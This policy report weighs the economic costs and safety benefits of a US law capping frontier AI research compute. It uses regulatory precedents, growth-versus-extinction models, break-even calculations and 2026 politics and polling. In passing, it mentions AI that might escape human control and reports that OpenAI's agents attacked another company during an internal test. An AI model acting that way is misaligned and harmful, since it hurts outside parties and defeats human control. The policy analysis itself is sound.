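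The pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* blames regulation for much of the rise in nuclear plant costs and points to two sudden jumps. After a court ruled in 1971 that reactors needed broader environmental reviews, new plants took over two years longer to build and cost about 25% more. Reactors under construction during the Three Mile Island accident had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants. The timing is good evidence that new rules mattered, but the institute concedes that wages, materials and a lack of standard designs also raised costs. Costs were already rising before either jump. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* cites an increase of 15–20% in the year to March 1968, about six points of it from labour and materials.

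*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) tries to separate the causes of rising construction costs. For one standard reactor design, 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. For the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor, safety procedures that interfered with construction accounted for about 30% of the cost increase between 1976 and 2017. The Institute for Progress applies this 30% figure to whole plants, but the building's direct costs are only 3–4% of a plant's total. Even for the building, the figure probably understates how much of the increase was due to safety, because safety goals also influenced design changes that the study counts separately.

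*The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in states with pro-environmental politics, but coal plants did not. Higher wages and steel prices would have raised the cost of both, so opposition to nuclear power probably added to its cost.

Companies in other countries kept building reactors. China, South Korea, India and Russia build them for under $3,000 per kilowatt, according to the MIT Climate Portal, while Eash-Gates and colleagues put the cost of the latest two American reactors at about $11,000 per kilowatt. But China's nuclear output started from zero in 1993 and was still only 62% of the American level in 2025.

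The economic cost of forgoing cheap nuclear power was modest. Americans spend a little under 2% of GDP on electricity, so they would save about 0.4% of GDP a year if cheap reactors had cut the price by a quarter. The harm to health may have been greater. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) estimates that Americans lost 141 million years of life to air pollution because fewer reactors were built after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, though it warns against taking such numbers literally. It also finds that utilities kept old reactors running past their planned retirement, and that these reactors have more accidents. A law that stops new AI models could reduce safety in the same way if companies keep using old models that are less safe than their replacements would have been.

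### Drug approval

Since 1962, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required companies to prove that a new drug is effective as well as safe. The number of new drugs fell from about 50 a year in the late 1950s to 17 a year in the late 1960s. Development time rose from a couple of years to most of a decade by the mid-1970s.

The economist Sam Peltzman estimated the cost of drug regulation to consumers in 1973, as the Becker Friedman Institute describes. He compared what consumers gained by avoiding useless drugs with what they lost because useful ones never arrived. The net loss was about as large as a 5–10% tax on prescriptions. Americans now spend roughly $450 billion a year on prescriptions, so a tax of that size would cost them about 0.1% of GDP.

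The harm the rule prevented is harder to measure. Supporters often cite thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. An FDA reviewer kept it off the American market, but critics quoted by Econlib point out that the safety rules of 1938 were enough to reject it. The FDA's review of older medicines is better evidence for the 1962 law. Of about 3,400 products already on sale, the agency found that more than 1,000 didn't work.

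Peltzman thought the losses from such drugs were trivial compared with the gains from innovation. Mulligan (2022), in *Peltzman Revisited*, adds that patients waiting for a new drug may turn to unsafe treatments outside the FDA's control, and finds that the fast approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. These are good arguments for quick decisions about medicines. They apply less to AI that could escape human control, because people might be unable to stop it, whereas doctors can stop prescribing a bad drug.

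### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The EU approved no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004 because several governments blocked them. Approvals for import then resumed, but European farmers still grow only one such crop, an insect-resistant maize, on less than 1% of the EU's maize land. In the United States, over 90% of maize, soya and cotton is genetically modified. Some research also left Europe. In 2012, the German chemical company BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to North Carolina.

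Most Europeans hardly noticed the cost of restricting genetically modified crops. The EU's maize harvest is worth about €12 billion a year. If insect-resistant maize raised yields by 10% on a quarter of the maize land, farmers would gain about €300 million a year, or about 0.002% of the EU's GDP. Europe also imports millions of tonnes of genetically modified soya to feed its animals, so it benefits from a technology its own farmers barely use.

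Besides regulation, modified crops in Europe faced public distrust of food regulators. Mad cow disease and other food scandals had caused this distrust, although none of them involved modified crops.

### Data protection in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how companies may use personal data, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared funding for European and American technology companies from July 2017 to September 2018. It used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the American change from the European change so that anything affecting both places equally cancels out. Relative to American deals, the number of European deals fell by 17.6% and their average size fell by 39.6%.

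The version of the study published in 2021 used data from January 2014 to April 2019 and found 26.1% fewer deals a month, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The effects were largest in the first six months, and the youngest companies lost more than average.

This method exaggerates the loss if investors move money from Europe to the United States. If each starts with 100 deals and ten move, Europe has 90 and the United States 110, so Europe appears to have lost 18% of its deals when it lost 10%. Such moves probably don't explain the whole estimated loss, because the results were similar when the researchers compared Europe with countries other than the United States.

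Foreign investors reacted more strongly to privacy regulation than local investors did. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that European deals led by American investors fell by about 21%. Deals led by European investors fell by 13%, which was not statistically significant.

These results suggest that the earlier first-year estimate for the example rule, which assumed a 15% fall in AI investment, may be slightly low. A 26% fall would raise the loss from lower data-centre investment from 0.2% to 0.3% of GDP. This is a rough check, since investors in start-ups may cut spending more readily than companies with long contracts for chips.

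*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. Around the time GDPR took effect, about a third of the available apps disappeared and the number of new apps fell by 47.2%. The apps that disappeared accounted for only about 3% of all usage. The loss of new apps mattered more, because developers couldn't predict which apps would succeed. Usage of each new group of apps fell by 45.3%, almost as much as the number of apps in it. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps.

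Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) suggest that the apps may have disappeared because Google began a large purge of outdated apps at about the same time. Apple's store had no similar drop. Janßen and colleagues also had no unaffected region for comparison. About 42% of apps by EU developers disappeared within a year, but so did 38–50% of those from six countries outside the EU, so either the law or Google's purge affected apps everywhere. The fall in new apps is more convincing evidence against the law, because it also happened in Apple's store.

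Furman's *Regulating AI* cites the venture study as evidence that Europe's AI rules have slowed its AI progress. But the study measured the effects of a privacy law, years before the AI Act existed. It supports the narrower claim that costly and uncertain rules discourage investment in young companies.

### Stalling a technology for decades

Some people who favour a long AI pause argue that ordinary regulation can stall a technology for decades without a police state, and that the effect spreads to other countries. Nuclear power and genetically modified crops support the claim about stalling, but their buyers had good substitutes. Utilities could burn coal and gas, and farmers could plant ordinary seed. Patients often have no substitute for a new medicine, and the drug industry kept growing under strict rules. AI may be more like medicine, because businesses that want better models can't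 get the same work done as cheaply in another way.

The evidence that restrictions spread abroad is weaker. Makarin and colleagues found that reactor building fell mainly in democracies after Chernobyl, but those countries were reacting to the same accident, not to American law. Lund University describes a simpler explanation for the decline, that by the 1990s the world had run out of large, rich countries with fast-growing demand for electricity. China and Russia kept building, and Russia became the leading exporter of reactors. This precedent is discouraging for a domestic AI law because China is the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI.

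Whether research moves abroad also depends on what the law restricts. The drug and data rules apply to anyone who sells in the market, so a company can't escape them by moving its laboratory. Europe's crop rules also restricted field trials and farming, which gave BASF a reason to do its research elsewhere. The example rule restricts development, so it would create a similar incentive. Congress could weaken that incentive by applying the rule to every frontier company that sells AI services to Americans, wherever its chips are. This wouldn't affect Chinese companies that don't need American customers.

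### Growth without the restricted technology

The US economy kept growing at about 2% a year without cheap reactors because the costs calculated above were small, at roughly 0.4% of GDP for electricity, 0.1% for drugs and 0.002% for maize. Other industries kept growing, and engineers and investors could move to them. This record may not show that the economy would do equally well without better AI.

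They couldn't do this so easily if AI came to drive most innovation. If new ideas raise output by 2% a year, halting a technology that produces 5% of those ideas would lower growth to 1.9%, which few people would notice. Halting one that produces 80% would lower it to 0.4%. Researchers who moved to other fields would make up some of the difference, but they would lack the tool that had produced most of the ideas.

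Under a ban, growth could also continue at its usual 2% while the country gave up much faster growth, and without a recession people might not notice the loss. The example rule carries less of this risk because other industries could keep using AI in their own research.

### How AI differs from these technologies

None of the four technologies helped develop its own successors, so a year's delay in building a reactor, for example, didn't slow the engineers designing the next one. AI does help with AI research, so a delay also slows later research, and a company that secretly broke the rule would gain more than it would have with the earlier technologies.

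The private gains from AI are also larger than those from most of these technologies. Many American utilities could earn only the return that state regulators allowed, so they had limited reason to fight for reactors. Drug companies can earn billions from one product, yet the approval rules have lasted more than 60 years. But approval also helps them, because it reassures doctors and keeps out untested rivals. A limit on research would give a leading AI company no comparable benefit.

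These cases are also a biased sample, because three of the four are well known for slowing a technology. Airlines and carmakers grew enormously under strict safety rules. An analyst who considered all regulated industries would probably expect a smaller delay. The effects of regulation on nuclear power built up over more than a decade, whereas an AI takeoff might last 18 months.

### Rules that tighten over time

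The Institute for Progress reports that the number of official guides to acceptable reactor design grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Some changes corrected real mistakes. For example, designers hadn't considered earthquakes until a utility proposed a reactor near the San Andreas fault. Other changes mostly added paperwork. Some nuclear-grade parts cost 50 times as much as ordinary industrial ones, often because of extra testing and documentation rather than better performance. Regulators also changed the requirements for half-built plants, so workers had to tear out finished work.

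Officials have a reason to keep tightening rules, because the public blames them if they approve something that causes a disaster but rarely notices when a rule prevents a benefit. Courts can also extend a rule. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the law on genetically modified crops also covers gene-edited ones, and negotiators did not agree to exempt many of these until December 2025.

Tightening an AI law could greatly change its effects. If a regulator halved the effective research share under the example rule every six months, this would cancel out the growth of compute. The delay would then be 53 months, the same as with frozen compute, instead of ten, and the lasting loss of output could be up to five times as large. Lawmakers might want a stricter limit late in takeoff, but they should know how much delay and lost output it could cause before choosing it. Furman would have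 regulators count the harm from slower AI progress as well as the harm from AI, which would at least put those effects on record.

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Drug company fees have helped pay for FDA reviewers since 1992 under such a clause, and Congress has to renew the fees every five years. Before each renewal, the agency agrees to targets for faster reviews, and review times roughly halved in the first decade. The FDA takes the deadline seriously because it would lose the fees if Congress didn't renew them.

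A review date has less effect when the law stays in force regardless of the review. The GDPR requires the European Commission to report on the law every four years, but neither the 2020 report nor the 2024 report led to a change in its text. Even an expiry date may not lead to a serious review. Congress repeatedly renewed temporary surveillance powers from the USA PATRIOT Act before they lapsed in 2020.

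The sudden expiry of an AI rule could be dangerous. Suppose the example rule took effect at the start of takeoff and lapsed after two years. In Gan's equation, models would then be 47% of the way through takeoff, and companies with their full research compute restored would finish the rest in about two months. Without any law, the second half of takeoff would last about three months.

Congress could avoid this by making each tightening of the limits expire, rather than the whole rule. If the regulator lowered the research share, after a year the share would return to its original level in small steps unless Congress confirmed the change. The original limits would stay in force until a review date, then relax gradually if Congress did not renew them. A year is a long time in an 18-month takeoff, so the deadline might have to be six months, which Congress would struggle to meet.

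## Weighing lost growth against the risk of catastrophe

Comparing the money a slowdown costs with the lives it might save requires a common unit. Economists usually derive one from how much people pay to reduce their own risk of death. If drivers pay $1,000 for a safety feature that lowers their chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, they act as if a life were worth $10 million. Economists call this the value of a statistical life, and US agencies use figures of about this size to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. AI complicates the comparison because it could make people far richer, and extra money matters less to people who already have plenty.

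### Trading growth for a risk of extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a planner who cares equally about everyone should run an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everybody. While the AI runs, consumption grows at a rate g and the yearly chance of extinction is δ. After T years the planner switches it off, and the survivors consume the same amount forever. The planner chooses T to maximise

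e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The first factor is the chance of survival. The second is the utility, or wellbeing, that each survivor gets from a year's consumption, on a scale where death counts as zero. Running the AI for longer is worthwhile as long as

v(c) < g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about 6 in the United States today, because Americans value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year.

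If AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly chance of extinction, g/δ is 10, and the planner runs the AI until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, and v(c) equals 6 plus the natural logarithm of c, where today's consumption is 1. v(c) therefore reaches 10 when the logarithm reaches 4, which requires consumption to rise about 55-fold. That takes 40 years at 10% a year, and the chance of extinction by then is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.

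If the yearly risk is 2% instead, g/δ is only 5, and the planner never switches the AI on. Doubling the risk cuts the time the AI runs from 40 years to zero, so the result depends heavily on risk figures that Jones made up to illustrate the trade-off.

The answer also depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. Logarithmic utility means γ = 1. The next table keeps growth at 10% and the yearly risk at 1%.

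| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption multiplied by | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

When γ is 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, where consumption c is 1 today. Utility is therefore 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even unlimited wealth would make life only a sixth better. Logarithmic utility (γ = 1) has no ceiling, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds that result unappealing, and much of the economics literature assumes a γ above 1. But poorer people have more to gain from growth, so they might reasonably accept a gamble that richer people would refuse.

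### When AI also lengthens lives

Jones then considers a single decision to adopt AI, with a one-time risk of extinction. Without AI, the economy grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk the planner would accept.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
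| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or more, halving the death rate is worth far more than infinite wealth. The planner discounts the future by 1% a year, and 1% of people die each year, so the future is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years of life. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. A 25% chance of losing those 67 years leaves an average of 50, so the planner would break even at that risk without any extra consumption.

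Medicine is therefore a much better reason to take risks with AI than wealth is, if AI can double life expectancy. Caring more about future generations doesn't necessarily make the planner more cautious. When Jones discounts the future much less and sets γ to 2, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because all the later generations would live longer too.

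These limits apply to a choice between using AI and never using it. A government that found a 5% risk acceptable might still prefer to wait a year if that lowered the risk to 4%. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while safety research is reducing the danger, but leaves delay out of the calculations.

### Pausing to make AI safer

Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extends Jones's model to include ordinary growth and pauses. If the economy grows by 2% a year without AI, there is less reason to risk catastrophe for faster growth. With 10% growth from AI, a 1% yearly risk and nearly logarithmic utility, that ordinary growth shortens the time the planner runs the AI from 37 years to 15.

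Houlden also tests a six-month pause before using an AI that would bring 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe. The pause lowers the yearly risk to either 0.95% or 0.9%. It raises the total value of the future by 3.27% in the best case but lowers that value by around 0.4% in others, because the benefits of growth arrive later. The pause helps only if extra consumption keeps much of its value as people get richer. Even then, either the planner must care a lot about the future or the risk must fall to 0.9%.

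This means that a pause benefits the most cautious planners least. In Jones's original formula, a planner with a γ of 2 would use such an AI for about five years, while one with logarithmic utility would use it for 80. A slightly lower yearly risk matters much less over five years than over 80. The result therefore depends on the planner being able to switch the AI off safely at any time, which is an optimistic assumption for an AI that could cause human extinction.

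When Houlden let the planner choose the length of the pause, the original results favoured pausing only if safety improved quickly and either γ or the discount rate was low. A correction in August 2025 fixed code that had sometimes stopped at a choice that was better than similar ones but not the best overall. The new code finds worthwhile pauses that were missing from the original table. The old table is still in the article, so anyone who cites it as evidence against pausing should check the corrected results first.

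### The best timing for people now alive

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal. The analysis counts only people who are alive now. They have about 40 years left on average, and Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise this to about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it immediately raises life expectancy when

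(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure is based only on average lifespan. A 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives about the same average as a certain 40 years, but few people would consider the two equally good. Bostrom's later calculations account for such attitudes to risk and for the option of waiting while safety improves. The table gives some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, before adjusting for attitudes to risk.

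| Yearly fall in the risk, relative to its current level | Risk starts at 5% | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

If an immediate launch carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and that risk falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers it by two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people would die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so about 2% of people would die because of the wait. Valuing early years more than later ones usually makes the best wait longer, while a better quality of life after the launch makes it shorter.

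Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he favours developing it quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. This is an argument against the example rule, which puts most of its delay early in takeoff. However, his calculation assumes that a system causes no catastrophe before launch. OpenAI's agents attacked another company during an internal test, so building a dangerous system quickly and then studying it may be less safe than he assumes.

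Bostrom's conclusion also depends on whose interests count. Old and sick people gain most from an early launch, while young people lose less by waiting. The calculation excludes people who might live in later centuries, whose interests he leaves for future work.

### Waiting to learn about harms

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how quickly different industries should adopt a technology that might be harmful. If a disaster happens, some industries can't go back to the old technology. The longer society goes without a disaster, the less likely one becomes, so society learns about the risk by waiting.

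In their example, the chance that the technology is disastrous starts at 20%. If it is disastrous, the harm takes an average of 20 years to appear, half of the industries using the technology can't abandon it, and the damage is one to five times what those industries produce. The new technology grows by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one. Under the best policy, full adoption then takes about 40 years. If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years.

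Faster growth justifies slower adoption because a more capable technology also does more damage. The benefits also continue far into the future, so a short delay removes only a small part of them. Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth instead justifies faster adoption when the damage is smaller than what the technology produces.

In this model, companies adopt the technology too quickly because they don't bear all the harm. Governments can slow them down by taxing its use, or by banning it for a time in the most dangerous industries and letting the others decide for themselves.

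This is a better argument for caution in, say, running power grids than for the example rule, which doesn't limit what customers do with AI. Learning is also very slow in the example. The estimated chance of a disaster falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without one, but it is still almost 19% after an 18-month takeoff. The model also works only if growth stays below the discount rate, which is 4% in the example, so it can't represent an economy growing at 10%.

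### Paying to reduce the risk

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much society should spend to make it safer. The paper starts from the Covid pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those it threatened. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

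The main scenario assumes a 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time. Spending can eliminate at most half of this risk, and spending one year's entire GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best spending level averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

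None of this requires concern for future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending to prevent catastrophes. They think democratic governments can't base policy on the interests of people in the far future, because that would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

The example rule would cost about 0.6% of GDP in its first year, far less than Jones's average. But it might lower output permanently, and nobody knows how much safety a year of delay provides. Jones had to make an assumption about how effective spending would be, and any estimate for a slowdown has to make a similar assumption about delay.

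### A break-even calculation

One way around that weakness is to calculate how much the example rule would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe to justify its cost. The calculation is original to this report and covers only the United States.

The rule's ten-month delay lowers output in every later year by 0.8% if AI adds one percentage point to annual growth, and by 8% if it adds ten. If the discount rate is two percentage points higher than economic growth, the total present value of these losses is the yearly loss divided by 0.02, or 40% of one year's GDP in the low-growth case and 400% in the high-growth case.

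US GDP is about $95,000 per person, so the rule would cost each person $38,000 in the low-growth case or $380,000 in the high-growth case. If we value a life at $10 million, the rule is worth its cost when it lowers each person's risk of death by at least about 0.4 percentage points in the low-growth case, or 4 in the high-growth case.

| Reduction in risk needed, in percentage points | AI adds 1 point to growth | AI adds 10 points |
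|---|---|---|
| Main calculation | 0.4 | 4 |
| A life is worth $13.7 million | 0.3 | 3 |
| Discount rate only one point above growth | 0.8 | 8 |
| AI's extra growth ends after 20 years | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Extra consumption loses value quickly (γ = 2) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Example rule and frozen compute | 2 | 17 |

The US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life for 2024 was $13.7 million, so the second row is more up to date than the first. The disruption of the first three years costs about 2% of one year's GDP, which adds only 0.02 points to the reduction needed. Wolfers (2026), in *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, similarly argues that Americans should be more comfortable with losing their bet on AI, because the investment amounts to only a year or two of GDP growth. That is a good answer to worries about data centres and share prices, but it doesn't apply to growth lost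 over decades.

The discount rate matters most in the high-growth case. If the economy grew by 12% a year, a discount rate two points above growth would be 14%. Such a high rate is easier to justify when people are getting rich so quickly. After 30 years they would be more than 30 times as rich as today and would hardly miss 8% of their income. The row for a γ of 2 accounts for this by using Jones's utility formula and discounting wellbeing by 1% a year. The reduction needed then falls from 4 points to 0.6, so the threshold of 4 is probably too demanding for anyone who doubts that extreme wealth is worth much.

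The calculation is also biased against the rule because it includes output that people not yet born would lose, but counts only the lives of people alive today. In one of Jones's variations, society cares about as many future people as are alive today, and values each of their lives at twice the remaining life of an average adult today. Counting future lives the same way here would triple the benefit and cut every figure in the table to a third.

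The value of a statistical life may overstate what people would give up to avoid large risks, because economists estimate it from small ones, such as 1 in 10,000. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 4% risk would be worth $400,000, more than most people could pay. The calculation also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, although many would consider extinction much worse. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* raises a broader objection.

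The 2026 paper accepts that models like Jones's are indispensable, but argues that consumption, utility and survival leave out much of what would make life with advanced AI good.

### Whether the rule could reduce the risk enough

Nobody can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe, so anyone using these thresholds has to guess it. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the risk to human survival was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50%. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, reports that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger puts it above 10% within a decade. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three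 years.

Even if the risk is high, the rule is justified only if it reduces that risk. In Gan's scenario with a racing follower, the example rule cuts the risk by about half if the danger ends when one country finishes takeoff, but by only 13% if it lasts until both do. Suppose the same proportions apply when the risk is lower.

| Starting risk at which the rule breaks even | AI adds 1 point to growth | AI adds 10 points |
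|---|---|---|
| Rule cuts the risk by half | 0.8% | 8% |
| Rule cuts the risk by 13% | 3% | 29% |

At the surveyed researchers' median estimates of risk, the rule is worth its cost in the low-growth case even if it works poorly. In the high-growth case, it is worth its cost only if it works well and the risk is near the upper median. Pairing the lowest risk with the highest growth would be a mistake, though, because, as Jones points out, an AI powerful enough to transform the economy is also the kind most likely to be dangerous.

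The rule could also fail to reduce the risk at all. Decker argues that if the leading companies paused, their rivals would catch up and take more risks, because a company needs a lead to take precautions that slow it down. If the law covered every American company, this objection would apply only to foreign rivals.

### Deaths from delay and the chance of a permanent halt

Deaths from delayed medicine raise the safety benefit the rule must provide. The earlier estimate of 130,000 deaths from a ten-month delay is about 0.04% of the US population, so it raises the threshold by 0.04 percentage points. If AI would halve mortality, the same delay would lead to 1.3 million deaths and raise the threshold by 0.4 points, doubling it in the low-growth case.

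Some supporters of regulation reply that a disease kills these patients, and that failing to speed up a cure is not the same as harming someone. That distinction may matter to who is to blame, but the deaths still matter when a government chooses between policies, just as deaths from an AI accident would matter even if the companies had good intentions.

A temporary slowdown might also become permanent. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) expects that a pause would frighten investors and probably end the AI boom. wolajacy thinks never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks a very long halt is unlikely, because people won't forget about a technology that could do so much good. She also thinks the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared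 with the harm from too little.

Under the main calculation's assumptions, permanently losing AI's extra growth would cost about 17 years' worth of GDP in the low-growth case and 42 in the high-growth case. A 2.4% chance of that loss would double the example rule's expected cost in the low-growth case, as would a chance of just under 10% in the high-growth case. Even a small chance of a permanent halt therefore adds a lot to the expected cost, though Grace may well be right that a permanent halt is unlikely. The example rule is less likely to cause one than a full pause is, because companies would keep earning money and improving their models. Limits that relax gradually unless Congress renews them would lower the risk further.

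## Judging whether such a law can be enacted

In the United States, a limit on AI R&D would need a majority in the House, 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of President Trump, who opposes slowing AI down. Most voters think AI is moving too fast, but AI was seldom the main issue in the last election. Before Trump leaves office in January 2029, Congress might pass a law requiring audits of AI companies, but it probably won't pass the example rule unless Trump changes his mind or a serious accident increases political support for it.

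### The votes in Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. *So, About That Election* (Washington Policy Review, 2026) counted at least 54 Democratic seats in the next Senate, including two independents who side with the party, and 254 in the House. Two Senate races and 19 House races were undecided at the time of the count on 8 November.

| Step | Votes needed if everyone votes | Democratic seats, at least | Republican votes needed, at most |
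|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 254 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 254 | 36 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 54 | 13 |

The last column assumes that every Democrat votes yes, which is unlikely for a strict law.

The 60-vote threshold exists because senators can keep debating a bill indefinitely unless 60 of them vote to stop. Democrats could abolish this rule with a simple majority. They could also use budget reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority but is limited to measures that mainly change taxes or spending. A cap on research compute wouldn't qualify, though a tax on it might.

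The bigger obstacle is a veto, which neither route gets around. Trump has promised both to use his veto and to work with Democrats (Landers, 2026, *Midterm voters rebuke Trump, handing Democrats both chambers of Congress*). Supporters could attach an AI rule to the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to block. Trump vetoed that bill in December 2020 and Congress overrode him, but its members were defending a bill they pass every year. They might drop an AI rule that put it at risk.

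### What the White House wants

Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, Roll Call reports. He also said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States leads China "by a lot". If he is right about the lead, it weakens his case against a short slowdown.

Vice President JD Vance has said that AI companies are begging for regulation (TechRadar, *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*). As a senator, he warned that premature regulation could protect established companies from competition (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Someone who holds that view may become more suspicious of a rule when the largest companies ask for it.

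The administration prefers voluntary commitments. Franzen cites a Semafor report that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, started the discussions behind the White House Accord and circulated wording that ended up in it. Basu reports that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and that his adviser David Sacks treated the Accord as settling the matter.

An agreement with China might change Trump's position, because he could present limits at home as part of a deal he had negotiated. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, has called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, made a similar appeal in a conservative newspaper. Public opinion gives Trump less reason to move than it gives Republicans in Congress, who, unlike him, will face the voters again.

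### What voters say

AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and only 8% too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was developing too quickly, as did 54% of Republicans.

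More Americans are negative than positive about AI, and this doesn't depend on one pollster's wording. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that all used random samples. In June, Pew asked 3,488 adults whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI, and 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited, and 37% chose a middle answer. In March, Quinnipiac asked 1,397 adults whether AI would do more good or more harm in their daily lives, and 34% chose good and 55% chose harm. Without a middle answer, a much larger share gave a positive view, but it was still smaller than the negative share.

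Support for particular measures is harder to determine. The next table compares questions from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and a Fox News poll described in Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025). It also includes two polls by groups that favour stricter AI rules, Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) and AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026).

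| Poll | People asked | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Adults, September 2026 | Require independent safety standards, even if this slows AI development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Adults, September 2026 | Four options for the pace of AI | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Future of Life Institute | Adults, October 2025 | Pause immediately until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds support |
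| Balara | Registered voters, December 2025 | Develop carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 carefully, 2 in 10 rapidly |
| AIPI | Voters, June 2026 | Required or voluntary government review of the most capable models | 65% required, 22% voluntary |

Nearly two-thirds of people support a pause when pollsters ask about it alone, but less than a third choose stopping when slowing down is also an option. The polls are a year apart, so wording may not explain the whole gap. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found in September 2026 that Americans want to slow AI rather than stop it. AIPI found a similar effect with data centres, where support for local bans fell from 57% to 38% when people could choose safety standards instead. A senator who votes for a pause because of the Future of Life Institute's figure could find that many constituents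 wanted something milder.

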